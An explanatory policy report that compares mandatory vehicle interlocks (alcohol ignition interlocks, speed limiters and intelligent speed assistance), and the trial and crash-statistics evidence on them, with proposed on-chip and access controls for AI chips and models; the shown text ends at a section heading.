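# Mandatory interlocks in vehicles and what they imply for controls on AI chips and models

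## What a mandatory interlock is, and which AI controls resemble one

An interlock is a device that keeps a machine from working until a condition is met. A microwave oven, for example, will not heat while its door is open. An interlock is mandatory when a law, court or regulator requires it, and road vehicles have some well-studied examples. Courts in many countries order convicted drink-drivers to install a breath tester that controls the car's starter, and many governments cap the top speed of heavy lorries. Researchers and legislators now propose comparable devices for artificial intelligence (AI), some inside the specialised chips that train and run AI models and others at the point where a user accesses a model.

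Laws can also use warnings, trackers and penalties to get people to follow a rule. A warning, such as a seat-belt chime, leaves the decision to the driver. A tracker records or reports what a machine does without stopping it, as a tachograph logs a lorry driver's hours. A penalty comes after the act and deters only people who expect to be caught. An interlock works without the driver's good will or a police officer nearby, but it must be installed, in working order and hard to bypass. Real devices also mix these functions. The alcohol interlock, for example, blocks, warns and tracks at different moments of a single trip.

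### How an alcohol interlock works

An alcohol interlock, or ignition interlock, is a breath tester that keeps a vehicle from starting if it detects too much alcohol on the driver's breath. The fullest public description is in *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013), guidelines from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that states may adopt when certifying devices.

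Before starting the engine, the driver blows into a handset. The device needs air from deep in the lungs, so the specifications require it to reject a sample of one litre and accept one of 1.5 litres. A sensor then measures the alcohol and compares it with the set point, the level at which the starter locks. NHTSA tests devices at a set point of 0.02 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath, a quarter of the 0.08 limit for drivers in nearly every US state, though states may choose their own set point. The specifications allow a device to wrongly block one test in 20 at a reading of 0.008 and to wrongly let one in 20 through at 0.032.

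A failed test temporarily locks the starter. The Florida Administrative Code sets the lockout at five minutes for the first failure and 30 minutes for the second. The second failure also counts as a violation, and the driver must then take the device to its provider within five days or face a permanent lockout.

A sober passenger could pass the first test for the driver. Devices therefore require further breath samples while the engine runs, as Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences*, a summary of a 2004 review of trials, explains. Under the NHTSA specifications, the first retest comes five to seven minutes after the start. The agency once intended drivers to pull over for retests. LifeSafer, a manufacturer, replied that drivers take at least 500,000 retests a day, 99% of them while moving, and NHTSA left the states to decide whether drivers must pull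 over.

Failing a retest does not stop the car, since cutting the engine in traffic would be dangerous. The device logs the failure and alerts the driver to get it serviced, and some models sound the horn. While the car is being driven, the alcohol interlock is therefore a tracker with a warning. It becomes a barrier again if the driver switches off the engine after the prompt for a retest, because the car will not restart without a service call.

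The log records the date, time, alcohol reading and outcome of every attempt to start the car, along with calibration checks, signs of tampering and any use of an emergency override. A court or licensing agency can read it after each service. Servicing also keeps the device accurate, because sensors drift. After 30 days the device displays a notice and begins a seven-day countdown. When the countdown ends, the car will not start until a technician has serviced the device. The technician checks that the sensor matches a sample of known strength to within 0.005 and downloads the log. This lockout applies whether or not the driver has been drinking. It forces the driver to report to someone at regular intervals, and it is the feature that the main proposal for AI chips most resembles.

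### Speed limiters and intelligent speed assistance

A speed limiter holds a vehicle to a fixed top speed. In a modern lorry, the engine computer restricts the fuel as the road speed approaches a stored maximum, so pressing the accelerator harder has no effect. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, notes in its *Briefing* on speed technology that lorries and buses in Europe already carry limiters by law. The limiter takes no account of the road, so a lorry capped at 90 km/h can still do 90 past a school. It is an interlock only in a loose sense, because it blocks higher speeds permanently instead of until the driver meets some condition, but the driver cannot choose to disregard it.

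Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) ties the cap to the local speed limit, which the car reads from road signs, from a digital map, or from both. The European Commission, the EU's executive, distinguishes three grades:

- Advisory ISA shows a signal or sounds an alert when the car exceeds the limit.
- Supportive ISA makes the accelerator push back against the foot, and the driver can override it by pressing harder.
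- Intervening ISA prevents speeding, for example by reducing the fuel supply.

According to SWOV, the Dutch road-safety research institute, compulsory intervening systems have the largest effect and advisory ones the smallest. However, the term "intervening" is used loosely. The Commission's intervening category includes systems that the driver can override by pressing hard on the pedal, and *Intelligent Speed Adaptation (ISA)*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), describes intervening systems that the driver can disengage at any time. Only a version with no override blocks the driver as an alcohol interlock does, so a study of "intervening ISA" may concern something weaker than the name suggests.

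The EU has made ISA a condition for approving new vehicle models, but in a mild form. Under the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021), the car must display the speed limit and must either warn the driver or control the speed. The driver can switch the system off, but it comes back on at the next start. The system may not record speeding incidents beyond what its own operation or other vehicle rules require. ETSC had backed an off switch to help the public accept the technology.

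### Devices for offenders and devices for everyone

In the United States, a court or licensing agency orders an alcohol interlock as a sanction after a conviction, often as a step towards getting a full licence back. When NHTSA wrote its specifications in 2013, all 50 states had interlock laws. Eighteen required or strongly encouraged the device for every drink-driving offender, and another 20 required it for repeat offenders or drivers with a very high alcohol level. Speed limiters and ISA, by contrast, come with the vehicle regardless of who drives it.

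The difference affects almost everything a researcher might measure. An offender has already broken the rule once and may have a second car in the household. The authorities know who he is and can read the device's log, but the device does nothing until he installs it, and Cochrane found that few offenders do so when given the choice. A factory device comes in every new vehicle, so drivers don't have to install it. But most of the drivers it constrains would never have caused harm, so its errors and inconvenience fall largely on innocent people, and the government needs the general public to tolerate it.

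### Controls in AI chips

AI chips are processors for the large calculations behind AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China and some other countries. Smugglers evade the restriction by diversion, moving exported chips to a buyer or country that the export licence does not allow. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed building the rule into the chip. An on-chip mechanism is a function in the chip or its firmware (its built-in low-level software) that checks, reports or restricts how or where the chip is used. CNAS distinguished "verification", which lets a chip's user prove to an outsider what the chip is doing, from "operating licenses", without which the chip will not run.

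*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing in more detail than its other blocking designs. A regulator or manufacturer issues a digitally signed licence for a fixed amount of computing, and the chip checks the signature itself. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence. A missed service visit on an alcohol interlock similarly stops the vehicle until its owner goes back to an authority. Unlike the breath test, the licence does not check the operator's conduct at the moment of use, so the issuer has to judge that separately before renewing.

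Location verification checks where a chip is, either by physical inspection or by timing its replies to servers in known places. Signals take time to travel, so the delay indicates roughly how far away the chip can be. On its own, location verification only reports where a chip is. O'Gara and colleagues note that a designer could combine it with a lock that disables chips in forbidden countries, but the current policy debate mostly concerns the reporting version. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), values it for generating leads for inspectors and raising smugglers' costs, but stresses that it has significant shortcomings. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, also stops at tracking. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip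 Security Act* (2026), would require a mechanism that can verify whether someone has diverted exported chips. Periodic audits at the buyer's site could satisfy that requirement.

A third chip function is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement that proves its identity and the software it is running. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, uses it in a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The chip signs measurements of its own state, and a company server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The software is read-only. When NVIDIA announced it as an optional service in December 2025, the company said its chips have no kill switches. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are firms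 that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Even where it becomes compulsory, it only tracks chips, and a failed check does not switch anything off.

### Controls on access to models

Licence-gated access lets only verified or approved users reach an AI model or one of its functions. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, which answer requests only from accounts that have passed a check, for instance of identity or employer. This control blocks use, but it tests who the user is, so an approved user with bad intentions passes. In that respect it is closer to a card reader on the ignition than to a breath test. Gating also works only if the developer holds the only copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run it without going through the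 developer's servers. Terms of use on such a model may forbid certain purposes, but like a penalty, they apply after the fact and only if somebody enforces them.

### How to judge an interlock

The benefit of a blocking device depends on more than whether it blocks. Five measures cover most of what researchers have studied about interlocks on the road, and each has a counterpart for AI.

| Measure | What it describes | Example on the road | Example for AI |
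|---|---|---|---|
| Effect while fitted | Fall in the harmful act among people who have the device, for as long as they have it | Fewer drink-driving arrests during the interlock period | Less misuse of a model after gating |
| Coverage | Share of the people or machines under the rule that have a working device | Convicted drivers with an interlock in the car | Advanced chips with the mechanism, counting older stock |
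| Circumvention | Defeating the rule, by tampering or by using a machine without the device | Driving a relative's car | Altering a chip, or turning to an open-weight model |
| False lockout | Blocking someone who met the condition | A sober driver with a faulty sensor | A lawful data centre during an outage at the licence issuer |
| Public acceptance | Whether people put up with the device | Support for compulsory ISA in surveys | Chip buyers' tolerance of location checks |

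Studies of offenders usually report the effect of interlocks as a change in recidivism, meaning a further offence by someone already caught. They count these offences as re-arrests or reconvictions. NHTSA uses "circumvention" narrowly, for getting past the breath test, and calls physical interference "tampering". Neither term covers a driver who takes another car.

The overall effect of an interlock programme depends on both how well the device works and how many drivers have it. In the one randomised trial that Cochrane's 2004 review included, drivers with an interlock had a 64% lower risk of reoffending while the device was in the car (relative risk 0.36). If one convicted driver in ten had the device and the other nine behaved as before, offences across the whole group would fall by only about 6% (0.64 × 0.10). This assumes that drivers with and without the device would otherwise have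 offended equally often. If the more careful ones volunteer, the gain is smaller.

The association of US motor vehicle administrators told NHTSA that sensors that react to substances other than alcohol cause unwarranted lockouts and make drivers less willing to accept interlocks. The 2013 specifications therefore require a device to distinguish alcohol from acetone and cigarette smoke. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alerts could disrupt a cluster of thousands of AI chips. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 had one false lockout every ten years, the cluster would have nearly three a day.

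No published study has measured whether any AI control, on chips or on models, reduces the harm that motivated it. CSET assesses location verification for feasibility, cost and likely use to investigators, and O'Gara and colleagues describe designs and open technical questions. Such work can show that a mechanism would function, but not that it would reduce attacks or illicit training runs. By 2004, Cochrane's reviewers had found eleven controlled trials that compared the later offences of drivers with and without alcohol interlocks. Until someone runs similar studies of AI controls, evidence from vehicles has to serve as a substitute.

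## Controlled trials of alcohol interlocks and speed limiters

Only one of the eleven controlled trials in Cochrane's 2004 review assigned drivers to the alcohol interlock at random. In most of the others, judges or drivers decided who got the device. Drivers who accept an interlock differ from those who refuse one, so a gap in later arrests may be due to the drivers rather than the device. Random assignment gives each group, on average, the same mix of careful and reckless drivers, so any later gap in arrests comes from either the programme or chance.

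### The first Maryland trial

*Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (Beck, Rauch and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial conducted with Maryland's Motor Vehicle Administration, the state's licensing agency. It followed 1,387 drivers with at least two alcohol traffic violations in the previous five years or three in the previous ten. All had lost their licences and applied to get them back, and a board of physicians had judged them recovered enough to drive.

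The interlock group had 698 drivers. For one year, a restriction on their licences allowed them to drive only vehicles with an interlock. They had 45 days to install the device or face suspension. A driver without a car could instead sign a waiver promising not to own or drive any car that lacked an interlock. The other 689 drivers were subject to Maryland's usual rules, which were fairly strict. Their licences forbade driving after any alcohol, and most had to report regularly to a probation monitor who checked on their drinking and their attendance at treatment.

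During the first year, 17 drivers in the interlock group (2.4%) and 46 in the control group (6.7%) committed an alcohol traffic violation, which gives the relative risk of 0.36. This estimate is imprecise because only 63 drivers offended. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 0.63, which corresponds to a reduction in risk of 37% to 79%. The programme meant about one fewer offender for every 24 drivers assigned to it.

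Cochrane's reviewers present the 0.36 as the effect while the device is in the car, but just over a third of the interlock group never had one. In that group, 396 drivers (57%) installed the device and another 46 (7%) had it for part of the year and a waiver for the rest. A further 158 (23%) met the programme's terms by signing a waiver for the whole year. The remaining 98 (14%) failed to comply, and their licences stayed suspended. Drivers who installed the device were also slow to do so. Only 46% of them had it within a month, and the share with one in the car peaked at 82% in the sixth month.

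Beck and colleagues counted all 698 drivers in the interlock group, whether or not they installed the device, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis. Drivers who ignore an order to install an interlock may be the ones most likely to drive drunk. Dropping them while keeping their counterparts in the control group would have lost the balance that random assignment had created. The figure of 0.36 therefore measures the combined effect of a marked licence, the threat of suspension, close monitoring by the agency and, for just under two-thirds of the drivers, a device.

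The 17 offenders in the interlock group included ten who had installed the device, two who had signed waivers and five who had failed to comply. Only about 1% of the waiver signers offended, a lower rate than among installers. The numbers are small and drivers were not randomly assigned to these subgroups, but drivers without the device clearly contributed to the programme's result. Some of them may have driven less, or not at all.

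The later Maryland researchers calculated that installers in this first trial had 0.38 times the control group's risk. This is close to 0.36, so treating the 64% reduction as the effect while the interlock was fitted makes little numerical difference. But the 0.38 figure is weaker evidence because it compares drivers who chose to install interlocks with the whole control group.

Arrests also capture very little drunk driving. Beck and colleagues cite estimates that a driver would have to drive drunk at least 200 times to be arrested once. Both groups are undercounted, so the ratio between them can still be right, but the trial could not measure how many drunk trips the programme prevented.

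Most drivers had the device removed after the first year. In the second year, 24 drivers in the interlock group (3.5%) and 17 in the control group (2.6%) committed a violation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also biased against the interlock because it excludes everyone who offended in the first year, which removed 46 drivers from the control group and only 17 from the interlock group. The interlock group therefore probably still included some drivers whom the programme had kept from offending, while similar drivers in the control group had been excluded.

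Over the full two years, counting every driver, 41 interlock drivers (5.9%) and 63 control drivers (9.1%) offended, a relative risk of 0.64 (interval 0.44 to 0.94). The entire reduction came in the year of the restriction. The control group's rate fell sharply from the first year to the second, and Beck and colleagues suggest that chronic offenders who reoffend tend to do so soon after getting their licences back. If so, the interlock was in place when the risk was highest.

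### The second Maryland trial

Eleven years later, Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues (2010) reported a larger trial in the same state in *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions*. The restriction lasted two years instead of one, to test whether longer exposure would have a lasting effect. The 1,927 drivers entered the trial in 2000 and 2001 and averaged 3.3 earlier alcohol violations. The researchers tracked them for two years with the restriction and two years after it.

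| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,387 | 1,927 |
| Length of restriction | 1 year | 2 years |
| Interlock group with the device at some point | 63% | 68% |
| Interlock group that failed to comply | 14% | 22% |
| Fall in risk during the restriction | 64% | 36% |
| Fall in risk afterwards | None | 26% |
| Fall in risk over the whole study | 36% over 2 years | 32% over 4 years |

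The figures for the second trial are adjusted for age, sex, race and earlier offences. Without adjustment, the three reductions are slightly smaller, at 31%, 24% and 29%.

While the restriction was in force, the interlock had a smaller effect in the second trial than in the first, and Rauch and colleagues mainly blame weak supervision. In the first trial, agency staff monitored compliance closely and suspended drivers who broke the terms or sent them back to the medical board. By the second, the staff had changed and almost nobody was enforcing the rules. Drivers disconnected the device, refused retests while driving or repeatedly blew over the legal limit, and faced no penalty. At the end, the agency sent participants a letter congratulating them on completing the programme.

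This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. Rauch and colleagues thought the larger share of non-compliers was unlikely to be the main cause, because drivers who installed the interlock also did worse than in the first trial (0.49 times the control group's risk, against 0.38). Other conditions had also changed. Maryland lowered its legal alcohol limit from 0.10 to 0.08 in October 2001, while drivers were still entering the study, and police enforcement may have shifted in ways that nobody measured. The team later ran a third trial that compared closer monitoring with standard monitoring. If the team is right about the cause, similar hardware under a similar legal restriction produced little more than half the benefit once officials stopped acting on the logs.

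Unlike the first trial, the second also found fewer offences among interlock drivers after the device was removed. This 26% reduction is less certain than the others, since its interval runs from about 2% to about 44%. Some of the difference between the trials may come from how they counted offences in the later period. Rauch and colleagues included violations by drivers who had already offended during the restriction, whereas the first trial excluded those drivers from its second year.

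### Studies in which drivers chose the device

Most of the evidence on interlocks comes from weaker study designs. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011), a review for a US task force on preventive health, added four newer studies to Cochrane's eleven. The task force's summary, the Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, reports a median 67% fall in re-arrests while the interlock was fitted, based on 13 studies. The search ended in December 2007, so that figure excludes the second Maryland trial, which found a smaller effect.

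The typical study compared offenders who had taken an interlock with offenders whose licences stayed suspended. Often only a small share of the eligible drivers had taken one, and the two groups differed in ways that bear on risk. Elder and colleagues found that interlock groups tended to be older and better paid, which would make them look safer. They also tended to drive more and to have more offences, or more serious ones, which would make them look more dangerous. The bias could therefore run in either direction. The following figures from their review show how far the results vary:

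| Programme | Eligible offenders who took part | Relative risk while fitted | Relative risk after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, first trial (randomised) | 64% | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| Hamilton County, Ohio | 40.5% | 0.33 | Not reported |
| Oregon | 18% | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Quebec, repeat offenders | 13% | 0.34 | 1.93 |
| Alberta, second-time offenders | 8.9% | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| West Virginia, second-time offenders | 1.9% | 0.25 | 2.06 |
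| North Carolina | 1.8% | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| Colorado | Under 1% | 0.16 | 0.58 |

The strongest results come from Alberta and Colorado, where few offenders took part. This would be expected if the most willing volunteers were also the safest drivers, although North Carolina also had low take-up and its result was more ordinary. Selection can also occur after enrolment. In a Swedish programme, none of the 171 participants was re-arrested, against 4.4% a year in the comparison group, but the count excluded everyone expelled for failing to follow the programme's alcohol treatment plan.

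Elder and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that the bias is small next to the real effect. The first is that the randomised trial produced a similar figure. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Maryland figure covers everyone assigned to the programme, while most of the others cover only drivers who had the device. The better reason is that in most studies, installers' re-arrest rates rose back to about the level of the comparison group after the interlock was removed. If installers were simply more careful people, their rates would have stayed lower. Some doubt remains, since drivers who regain a full licence probably drive more than those still under suspension, and the extra driving could hide a more cautious temperament.

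One study avoided the problem by counting every offender in a county. A judge in Hancock County, Indiana, ordered convicted drivers who owned a vehicle to install an interlock and threatened house arrest if they refused, and 62% of offenders installed one. Re-arrests fell by 40% among first-time offenders and 22% among repeat offenders, compared with six other counties around Indianapolis. Some repeat offenders were followed for years after the device was removed, which dilutes the second figure. The evidence is weak because it comes from one county with one determined judge. Still, the results there and in the second Maryland trial suggest that a programme's effect on all the offenders it targets is well below the 67% for drivers with a device in the car.

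### Incapacitation or learning

An interlock could reduce drunk driving by incapacitation, which stops the driver only while the device is fitted, or by teaching the driver to behave differently even after it is removed. The device can be temporary if the driver learns from it, but otherwise it has to stay in the car for as long as the danger lasts.

Most of the evidence suggests that interlocks prevent drink-driving while they are fitted but do not lastingly change drivers' behaviour. In the non-randomised studies in the Cochrane review, the median relative risk after removal was 0.93, with the middle half of the results between 0.67 and 1.36. The Community Guide also found, across eleven studies, that re-arrest rates returned to those of the comparison groups after removal. Two later evaluations in New Mexico found that re-arrests were 65% lower among repeat offenders and 61% lower among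 first-time offenders while the device was fitted, with no statistically reliable difference afterwards.

A few programmes depart from the pattern. Illinois drivers were still re-arrested about half as often as the comparison group in the two years after removal, but that group was made up of drivers from the three years before the programme began, so any general decline in drunk driving would have made the interlock look more effective. In Quebec and West Virginia, repeat offenders who had used the interlock did roughly twice as badly as the comparison group after it was removed.

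That leaves the carry-over in the second Maryland trial as the main evidence for learning. Rauch and colleagues explain it with behavioural psychology. A drunk driver who gets home without meeting the police is in effect rewarded, and after many such trips he learns that driving drunk is safe. With an interlock, each failed breath test brings an immediate, small punishment instead. They suggest that two years of this may have taught drivers what one year could not.

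The trial cannot confirm that drivers learn from long interlock use, because the two trials differed in supervision as well as length, and the drivers had already completed the treatment that the state required before relicensing. The lasting effect also appeared in the trial with the laxer programme, which fits the theory poorly. A modest learning effect after long use is possible, but a legislator who counted on one would be relying on a single result.

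Because Elder and colleagues accept the incapacitation reading, they recommend longer periods with the device, or removal only after several months without a positive breath test. A driver could meet the second condition by leaving the car parked, so Elder and colleagues would also require proof of continued driving, such as odometer readings. They want programmes to combine the interlock with treatment for alcohol problems, since the device does nothing about the drinking itself.

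### More driving, more crashes

The trials provide much less evidence on crashes, the harm that matters, than on re-arrest, which is a stand-in for it. The best crash data in the review came from Quebec, where researchers used single-vehicle crashes at night as a proxy for drunk driving. Among first-time offenders, these crashes were about as common with an interlock as under suspension (ratio 1.05). Among repeat offenders, they were less than half as common with an interlock (0.46), but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. Total crashes were more common with an interlock. First-time offenders with one had 3.56 times as many as suspended drivers, and repeat offenders had 2.16 times as many.

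An evaluation in California likewise found that interlock participants were 84% more likely to crash than the comparison group, though about as likely as ordinary California drivers. California DMV (2021), the state's licensing agency, reported a similar pattern in a later pilot programme. Participants were re-arrested less often than other offenders, though the gap shrank over time, and their crashes, including fatal and injury crashes, rose more than those of drivers who remained suspended.

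The likely reason is that drivers with interlocks drive more than suspended drivers. A suspended driver who obeys the suspension does not drive at all, and one who breaks it has reason to make few trips. The interlock lets people drive legally again, and people who drive more crash more, drunk or sober. An interlock makes a driver safer than the same driver would be without one, but it may well lead to more crashes than a suspension that the driver obeys.

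Elder and colleagues concluded that the limited evidence suggests fewer alcohol-related crashes while interlocks are fitted. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a later overview of systematic reviews, summarised their paper as showing no reduction. That summary is fair if it means that nobody had demonstrated a reduction, but the studies recorded too few of these crashes to rule one out.

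### Trials of intelligent speed assistance

Researchers can study speed more directly than drunk driving because a car can log its speed continuously, while drunk-driving arrests are rare. Speed trials therefore need fewer people and can compare each driver with themselves. World Highways' *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits* lists road trials in nine countries, including Sweden and the UK.

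The UK trials, led from the University of Leeds, used 20 cars in four successive rounds. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes two rounds in and around Leeds and two in largely rural Leicestershire. In each area, one round used private motorists and the other used people who drove for work. Each driver used a car for ordinary travel for six months, with ISA off for the first 28 days, on for the next 112 and off again for the last 28. If speeding falls in the middle phase and rises again in the last, a gradual trend is an unlikely explanation. The analysis covers 79 drivers and 570,660 km, of which 352,109 km were in the phase with ISA on.

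The system held a digital map of speed limits and ignored accelerator input that would take the car above the limit. According to *Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008), it could also brake gently, for instance downhill, and the pedal vibrated if the driver pressed too hard. Drivers could override the system by pressing a button on the steering wheel or flooring the pedal. It resumed control when the car dropped below the limit or entered a zone with a different one. By the European Commission's grades this was intervening ISA, though it was easy to override.

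While ISA was on, drivers covered a smaller share of their distance above the limit on roads with limits of 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph, and each reduction was statistically significant. On 60 mph roads, the shape of the road already kept most drivers below the limit, and the cars spent less than 1% of their distance in 20 mph zones, too little for a firm result. ISA affected the highest speeds much more than the average. It barely changed driving below the limit and bunched faster driving into a narrow band around the limit.

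Cars sometimes exceeded the limit even when nobody used the override. The engineers had allowed enough throttle for the cars to reach the limit uphill, which let them go slightly over it on flat or descending roads. The system also took a moment to respond when a car entered a slower zone. When it developed a fault, it stopped limiting the car's speed until the driver next restarted the car. Such an ISA fault reduces safety somewhat but strands nobody, unlike an alcohol interlock fault that prevents the engine from starting.

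As with the alcohol interlock, most of the benefit ended when the researchers switched ISA off after four months, and speeding came back. Lai and colleagues found no overall reduction in speeding between the first month and the last, although some individual rounds showed a carry-over. Drivers' stated intention to speed did fall, and was lowest at the end. They had also become less likely to think that speeding would get them to their destination sooner, but more likely to think that it would make them feel good.

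### Who overrode the system, and where

Drivers overrode ISA most on 70 mph roads, which in Britain are motorways and fast dual carriageways. Younger drivers overrode it more than older ones, and men more than women. Before the trial, the researchers used a questionnaire to divide participants into two groups by how strongly they intended to speed. The group with the stronger intention overrode ISA more overall, but the difference came from the fast roads, and the two groups behaved alike on 30 mph roads.

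Private motorists overrode the speed limiter slightly more than fleet drivers overall and more in town, but fleet drivers overrode it more on 70 mph roads. Lai and colleagues suggest that fleet drivers had absorbed the need to respect urban limits but felt little guilt about breaking the limit on fast roads. They concluded that there is generally a tendency for "those who need it most to use it least". Allowing overrides keeps the limiter tolerable, but weakens it most among the drivers for whom a government would want it.

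The project also fitted ISA to a 7.5-tonne lorry, which one driver used on a parcel route for nine weeks. He disliked it from the start, liked it less as the trial went on, and opposed fitting it to all lorries. He still sped less on every type of road. He overrode the system fairly often on 30 mph roads, where pedestrians and cyclists are most likely to be, but only once on 50 mph roads and never on 40 mph roads. One driver proves little, but his case shows that an ISA system with an override can slow down someone who resents it.

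Carsten (2016), in *Science behind ISA*, used this research to argue that the European Commission should require all new vehicles to have an ISA system that assists the driver and can be overridden. The EU rules that followed also accept a system that only warns. We therefore cannot infer from the reductions in speeding in the UK trials what a warning-only system will achieve.

### From trial participants to every driver

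None of these studies tested a rule that covers everyone. The Maryland drivers were repeat offenders who had applied for a licence and passed a medical review, so they do not represent even all repeat offenders, many of whom never apply. Each device would also prevent fewer violations among ordinary drivers, who offend less often. In the first trial's control group, 6.7% committed a violation within a year, and the programme kept about one in every 24 drivers assigned to it from doing so. If only 0.5% of ordinary drivers would commit such a violation in a year, the same 64% reduction would stop one offender for roughly every 310 devices, while all 310 drivers would bear the cost and the risk of false lockouts.

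The Maryland programme also relied on the state's powers over offenders. Officials could read a driver's log and suspend his licence, and the weaker second result suggests that this supervision mattered. No agency could supervise every motorist that closely. But the trials may understate what a universal device could do, because an offender with an interlock can borrow a car without one, which would be impossible if every car had the device.

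The UK sample has different gaps. The volunteers responded to advertisements or recruitment at work and agreed to drive a lent car that recorded their speed ten times a second. The researchers turned away anyone with a drink-driving conviction or more than two accidents in the previous three years, which excluded some of the drivers a mandate would most need to reach. They also excluded people who regularly drove more than one vehicle, because the extra cars would have complicated the data, so the trials could not show how many drivers would avoid ISA by taking another car.

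Drivers could override the system in all the road trials. Carsten and colleagues tested a version with no override only in a driving simulator, with 26 people. Participants on the road felt at greater risk with ISA when overtaking or keeping up with fast traffic. Nobody knows whether that feeling would grow without the override or fade once the surrounding cars had the same limit. A trial with 20 cars cannot answer this question, because almost every other car on the road was free to speed.

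## Crash statistics before and after a law

A law that orders every convicted drink-driver to install an alcohol interlock affects people whom no trial would enrol. Some install the device, some ignore the order, and some bargain the charge down to an offence that carries no interlock. Others, who have no conviction, may drink less before driving because they have heard about the penalty. Public crash records cover all of these drivers, so researchers can compare crashes before and after a law to estimate its effect on the whole population, and can count deaths instead of re-arrests. But this comparison lacks random assignment, because legislatures decide when to act and may do so when voters are already worried about drunk driving.

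### Separating the law from the trend

Road deaths rise and fall with the economy, the amount of driving and the safety of cars, so a fall after a new law proves little by itself. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the change in places without the law from the change in places with it, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose drunk-driving deaths drop from 6 to 5 per 100,000 people in states that adopt a law and from 6 to 5.6 in states that do not. The law's estimated effect is the difference between the two drops, 0.6 deaths per 100,000. This estimate is right only if both groups of states would have followed the same trend without the law.

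*State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) added a control series within each state, made up of drivers in fatal crashes that involved no impaired driver. If a recession keeps people at home, crashes with and without impaired drivers both fall, and the model does not attribute the shared decline to the law. The control series excluded sober drivers who had crashed with an impaired one. A successful law would reduce those crashes too, so including them would make the control series fall along with the outcome.

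However, sober crashes do not show changes that affect only drinkers. A state that passes an interlock law may add police checkpoints in the same year, and Teoh and colleagues had no consistent measure of enforcement. Many drivers in fatal crashes also have no alcohol test result, and the federal database fills the gaps with statistical estimates. Interlock laws also take time to work because police must catch offenders and courts must convict them, so a model that estimates an immediate effect may understate the eventual one.

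States without a law also become scarce over time. The Teoh study covers 49 states and Washington DC, leaving out California because its rules varied by county. In mid-2001, 34 of these 50 jurisdictions did not require interlocks for any particular group of offenders. By mid-2019, only six still had no such requirement.

### Three estimates for interlock laws

Three teams have estimated the effect of all-offender laws, which require an interlock after any drink-driving conviction, even a first. All three used the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, the US government's census of fatal crashes.

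| | McGinty and colleagues | Kaufman and Wiebe | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1982–2013 | 1999–2013 | 2001–2019 |
| Outcome | Fatal crashes with a driver at 0.08 or above, per licensed driver | Deaths in crashes where any driver had alcohol in the blood, per 100,000 people | Passenger-vehicle drivers at 0.08 or above in fatal crashes |
| Check on other causes | National rate of drunk-driving crashes, other safety laws | Trend in states without an all-offender law | Sober crashes in the same state and quarter, unemployment |
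| Model | Multilevel, monthly data | Linear regression, yearly data | Poisson (for counts), quarterly data |
| Estimate for all-offender laws | 7% fewer | 15% fewer | 26% fewer |

McGinty and colleagues (2017), in *Ignition Interlock Laws*, found the smallest effect, about 1,250 fatal crashes prevented since states began passing such laws in 1993, according to a university press release (Medical Xpress, *Ignition interlock laws reduce alcohol-involved fatal crashes*, 2017). McGinty's team thought it impossible to find a comparison group of states without interlock laws, because nearly all had some kind, so it used the national rate of drunk-driving crashes instead. Teoh and colleagues object that interlock laws, if they work, also lower the national rate, which makes the estimated benefit too small.

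*Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) compared 18 states that adopted all-offender laws between 2004 and 2013 with the other 32. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, gives the adjusted death rates as 4.7 per 100,000 people with the law and 5.5 without it. The effect became apparent three years after a law came into force.

The estimate is imprecise. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 review, gives the interval around the difference of 0.8 as 0.1 to 1.5 deaths per 100,000, or a reduction of 2% to 27%. The other two teams' results fall inside that range. Kaufman and Wiebe also checked ten states that had tested at least half of the drivers in fatal crashes, and found no statistically significant difference between alcohol-related and other crash deaths. Ten states may be too few to show a difference, but the check does not confirm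 the main result in the states with the best alcohol data.

Teoh and colleagues also estimated the effect of narrower laws. Compared with no requirement, laws covering only repeat offenders were associated with 9% fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes. The reduction was 20% for laws that also covered first offenders with a very high alcohol level (0.15 or above), and 26% for laws that covered all offenders. All-offender laws were also associated with 24% fewer drivers at 0.15 or above in fatal crashes, so they seem to work almost as well on heavy drinkers.

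### Why the estimates differ

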